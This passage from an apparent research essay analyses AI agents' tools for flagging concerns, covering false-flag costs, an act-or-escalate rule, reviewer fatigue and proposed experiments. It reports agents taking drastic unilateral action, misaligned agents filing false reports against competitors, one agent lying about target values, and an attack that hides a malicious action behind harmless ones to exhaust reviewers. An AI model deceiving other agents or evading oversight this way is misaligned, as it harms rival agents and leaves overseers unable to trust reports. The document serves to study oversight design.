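| Net effect | −3,400 | +600 |

With these invented numbers, the tool does net harm at the higher false-flag rate and net good at the lower one. It breaks even when 1,600 of the 999,900 sound tasks produce a false flag, a rate of about 0.16 percent. The formula for police force gives the same answer. At the higher rate, the false flags replaced actions that did an average of 0.32 units of harm (1,600 ÷ 5,000), less than a flag does.

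The table assumes that the tool prevents eight drastic acts at either rate. But an agent with a stricter threshold might also flag fewer of the cases in which it would otherwise have acted drastically. At the lower rate, the tool would still do net good if it prevented at least six of the eight.

The calculation so far leaves out the benefit of true flags, which could easily decide the result. Suppose the agent flags 50 of the 100 real problems, and each correct flag is worth 100 units after subtracting the effort of reading it. That adds 5,000 units. The tool then has a net benefit of 1,600 units even at the higher false-flag rate of 0.5 percent, and the break-even rate rises to 0.66 percent. At the 0.5 percent rate, the tool breaks even if each correct flag is worth 68 units.

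A correct flag has that value only if nobody would otherwise have found the problem in time. It adds much less if the agent would have mentioned the problem in its answer or a monitoring system would have caught it. Its value also depends on what it contains. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to rate the tickets about lasting barriers, and it rated 74 percent as containing enough information for a person to act on. Most of the others lacked a full account of what the agent had already done or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the models that wrote the tickets, although the rating was blind to which model had written each one.

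### When an agent should ask

An agent can't control how many tasks are sound, but it can decide how sure it needs to be before it proceeds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for this. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision is right, and let *R* be the cost of an error divided by the cost of asking a human. If asking costs 1 unit, an error costs *R*. Acting costs nothing when the agent is right, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *R*. The agent should act if that is less than 1:

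(1 − *p*) × *R* < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*R*

| Cost of an error relative to asking (*R*) | Act only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.5% |

In the invented example, suppose that letting a real problem through is 200 times as bad as raising a flag. The agent should then flag any task with more than a 0.5 percent chance of a problem. The chance for the average task is 0.01 percent, so the agent should do the work unless something in the task makes a problem more than 50 times as likely as usual.

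The rule assumes that the human always answers correctly and that the agent knows its own chance of being right. Errors in that estimate matter more as the stakes rise. If an agent overestimates its chance by 10 percentage points and *R* is 4, it will act when its true chance is just above 65 percent, with an expected loss of about 1.4 units, compared with 1 unit for asking. If *R* is 200, it will act when its true chance is just above 89.5 percent, with an expected loss of about 21 units.

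DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a human. A hint in the prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases and called it the model's implicit threshold.

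The thresholds ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over most cases even if the accuracy given in the hint were perfect. Size and family didn't predict the threshold, since GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, was at 91 percent. The best threshold is 75 percent if an error is four times as bad as asking, but the prompts in this comparison didn't specify how much worse an error was. The differences therefore show the models' defaults, which are mistakes only relative to how a particular user weighs errors against asking.

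The models were also overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66 percent). This estimate is indirect, because the researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it handed over cases when it had no hint.

Telling a model the penalties for errors and for asking helped mainly when it could reason before answering. The table shows how often two models' choices matched the rule when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking.

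| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No information about costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Told the costs, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training worked even better. Qwen3.5-9B learned to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected loss and follow the rule almost perfectly, even on a type of decision left out of its training. But without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually too high, and when an error counted four times as much as asking, it chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time. An agent at work seldom gets such a hint, so it has to estimate its own accuracy, which is harder than the arithmetic.

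### Reviewers who tire

The escalation rule treats every request for review as equally burdensome, but a person who receives 5,000 flags won't read the last one as carefully as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A language model scored each action's risk, and actions above a chosen score went to a reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent.

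| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds. Turan labelled the 125 actions by hand and a real model produced the risk scores, but the reviewer was simulated, and Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer would tire. Assuming such rapid fatigue makes it almost inevitable that sending fewer cases will sometimes be safer. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real reviewers.

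The two-thirds figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Turan chose mostly hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. If only one task in 10,000 has a real problem, the safest share to send is probably far smaller.

Reviewer fatigue can undo the benefit of correct flags in the invented example. At the 0.5 percent rate, reviewers receive about 5,050 flags, of which 50 are correct. If they can read only 2,000 carefully and let the rest pass without careful review, they will catch about 20 of the 50 problems. This reduces the value of correct flags from 5,000 units to 2,000, and turns the tool's net gain of 1,600 units into a net loss of 1,400. At the 0.1 percent rate, reviewers could read all 1,050 flags carefully and lose none of the benefit.

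An attacker could exploit this too. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the system sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it sent 26 percent, the attack began to work only after about 100 harmless actions.

### False reports between agents

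False flags can be deliberate. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups of agents competing to market products on social media, attract chatbot users or catch fish from a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused agent. Half of the agents were misaligned. Some of these had only been trained further on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code and harmful medical advice, and nobody had told them to abuse the reporting system.

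In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they still abused it by filing false reports against competitors. The system removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as the others. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, probably because overfishing by others reduced its own catch. Agents instructed to win at all costs did worse there, and their false reports removed most participants within three rounds.

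A tool that is mild for the agent using it can therefore severely harm someone else. How much harm it does depends on what happens after a report. Gomez's channel only placed the report in a queue, while this system acted on it immediately. When even a small model checked each report before the system acted, results improved in all 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent.

Removing agents that filed false reports was riskier. It worked very well against the most abusive agents, but it also punished honest mistakes, and in one chatbot setting it did worse than removing agents at random. A similar penalty for a single agent might reduce true flags as well as false ones.

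The most consistent method gave each agent a reliability score and penalized each successive false report more heavily. A new agent starts at 0.67. With a penalty factor of 3, one accurate report raises the score to 0.75, while one false report lowers it to 0.33 and a second to 0.17. Reports from agents with low scores carry little weight, so an agent that keeps making false reports soon can't trigger a check by itself. This method ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

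These results come from competitive simulations in which half of the participants were misaligned, so they don't show how often false reports would occur elsewhere. Agents can also mislead each other without accusing anyone. In a game in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent told another what various targets were worth, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. The lies steered the other agent towards less valuable targets and left better ones for the liar.

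### The missing experiment

To find out whether a flagging tool raises or lowers total intervention, researchers would need to give the same agents the same tasks with and without it, include both sound and troubling tasks, and count every kind of intervention. Gomez ran sound tasks without a flagging channel but not with one. Chen and colleagues ran sound tasks in both conditions, but their troubling tasks involved technical barriers, which give an agent no reason to report anyone to the authorities.

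*AgentAbstain* (2026) is a useful model for choosing the tasks. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should hold back, and scores each pair together. An agent that flags everything or nothing would fail half of each pair. Several people should judge which tasks are troubling. When Turan had a model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one considered 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. An agent's false-flag rate could therefore be high or low depending on who judged it.

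Four versions of each task would separate the tool from the advice that usually comes with it:

- no tool and no advice
- advice to raise concerns, but no tool
- a tool with a neutral description
- the same tool with a written threshold for using it

The researchers would record whether the agent in each run did the work silently, mentioned a concern, flagged it, refused, left, cheated or took drastic action. If flags rise on troubling tasks while refusals and drastic acts fall by the same number, flags are replacing other interventions. If flags rise on sound tasks while nothing else changes, the extra flags are additional interventions.

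Researchers would need a large number of sound tasks. Chen and colleagues' experiment had 816 clean runs with the tool. Even if none had produced a needless ticket, the true rate could be as high as 0.37 percent, more than twice the break-even rate of 0.16 percent in the first version of the invented example. Researchers would need about 30,000 sound runs to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.1 percent from 0.16 percent. That is feasible, since Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 runs in total, but the runs should cover many tasks, because repeated runs of the same task often give similar results.

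Drastic acts are too rare to study this way. If they occur eight times in a million tasks, 30,000 ordinary runs would probably include none. The researchers would have to include a much higher share of troubling tasks than agents meet in practice, measure how the tool changes behaviour on them, and weight the results by how common such tasks are in ordinary use. Developers could estimate that frequency by having people review a random sample of their agents' ordinary work, including tasks where the agent raised no concern.
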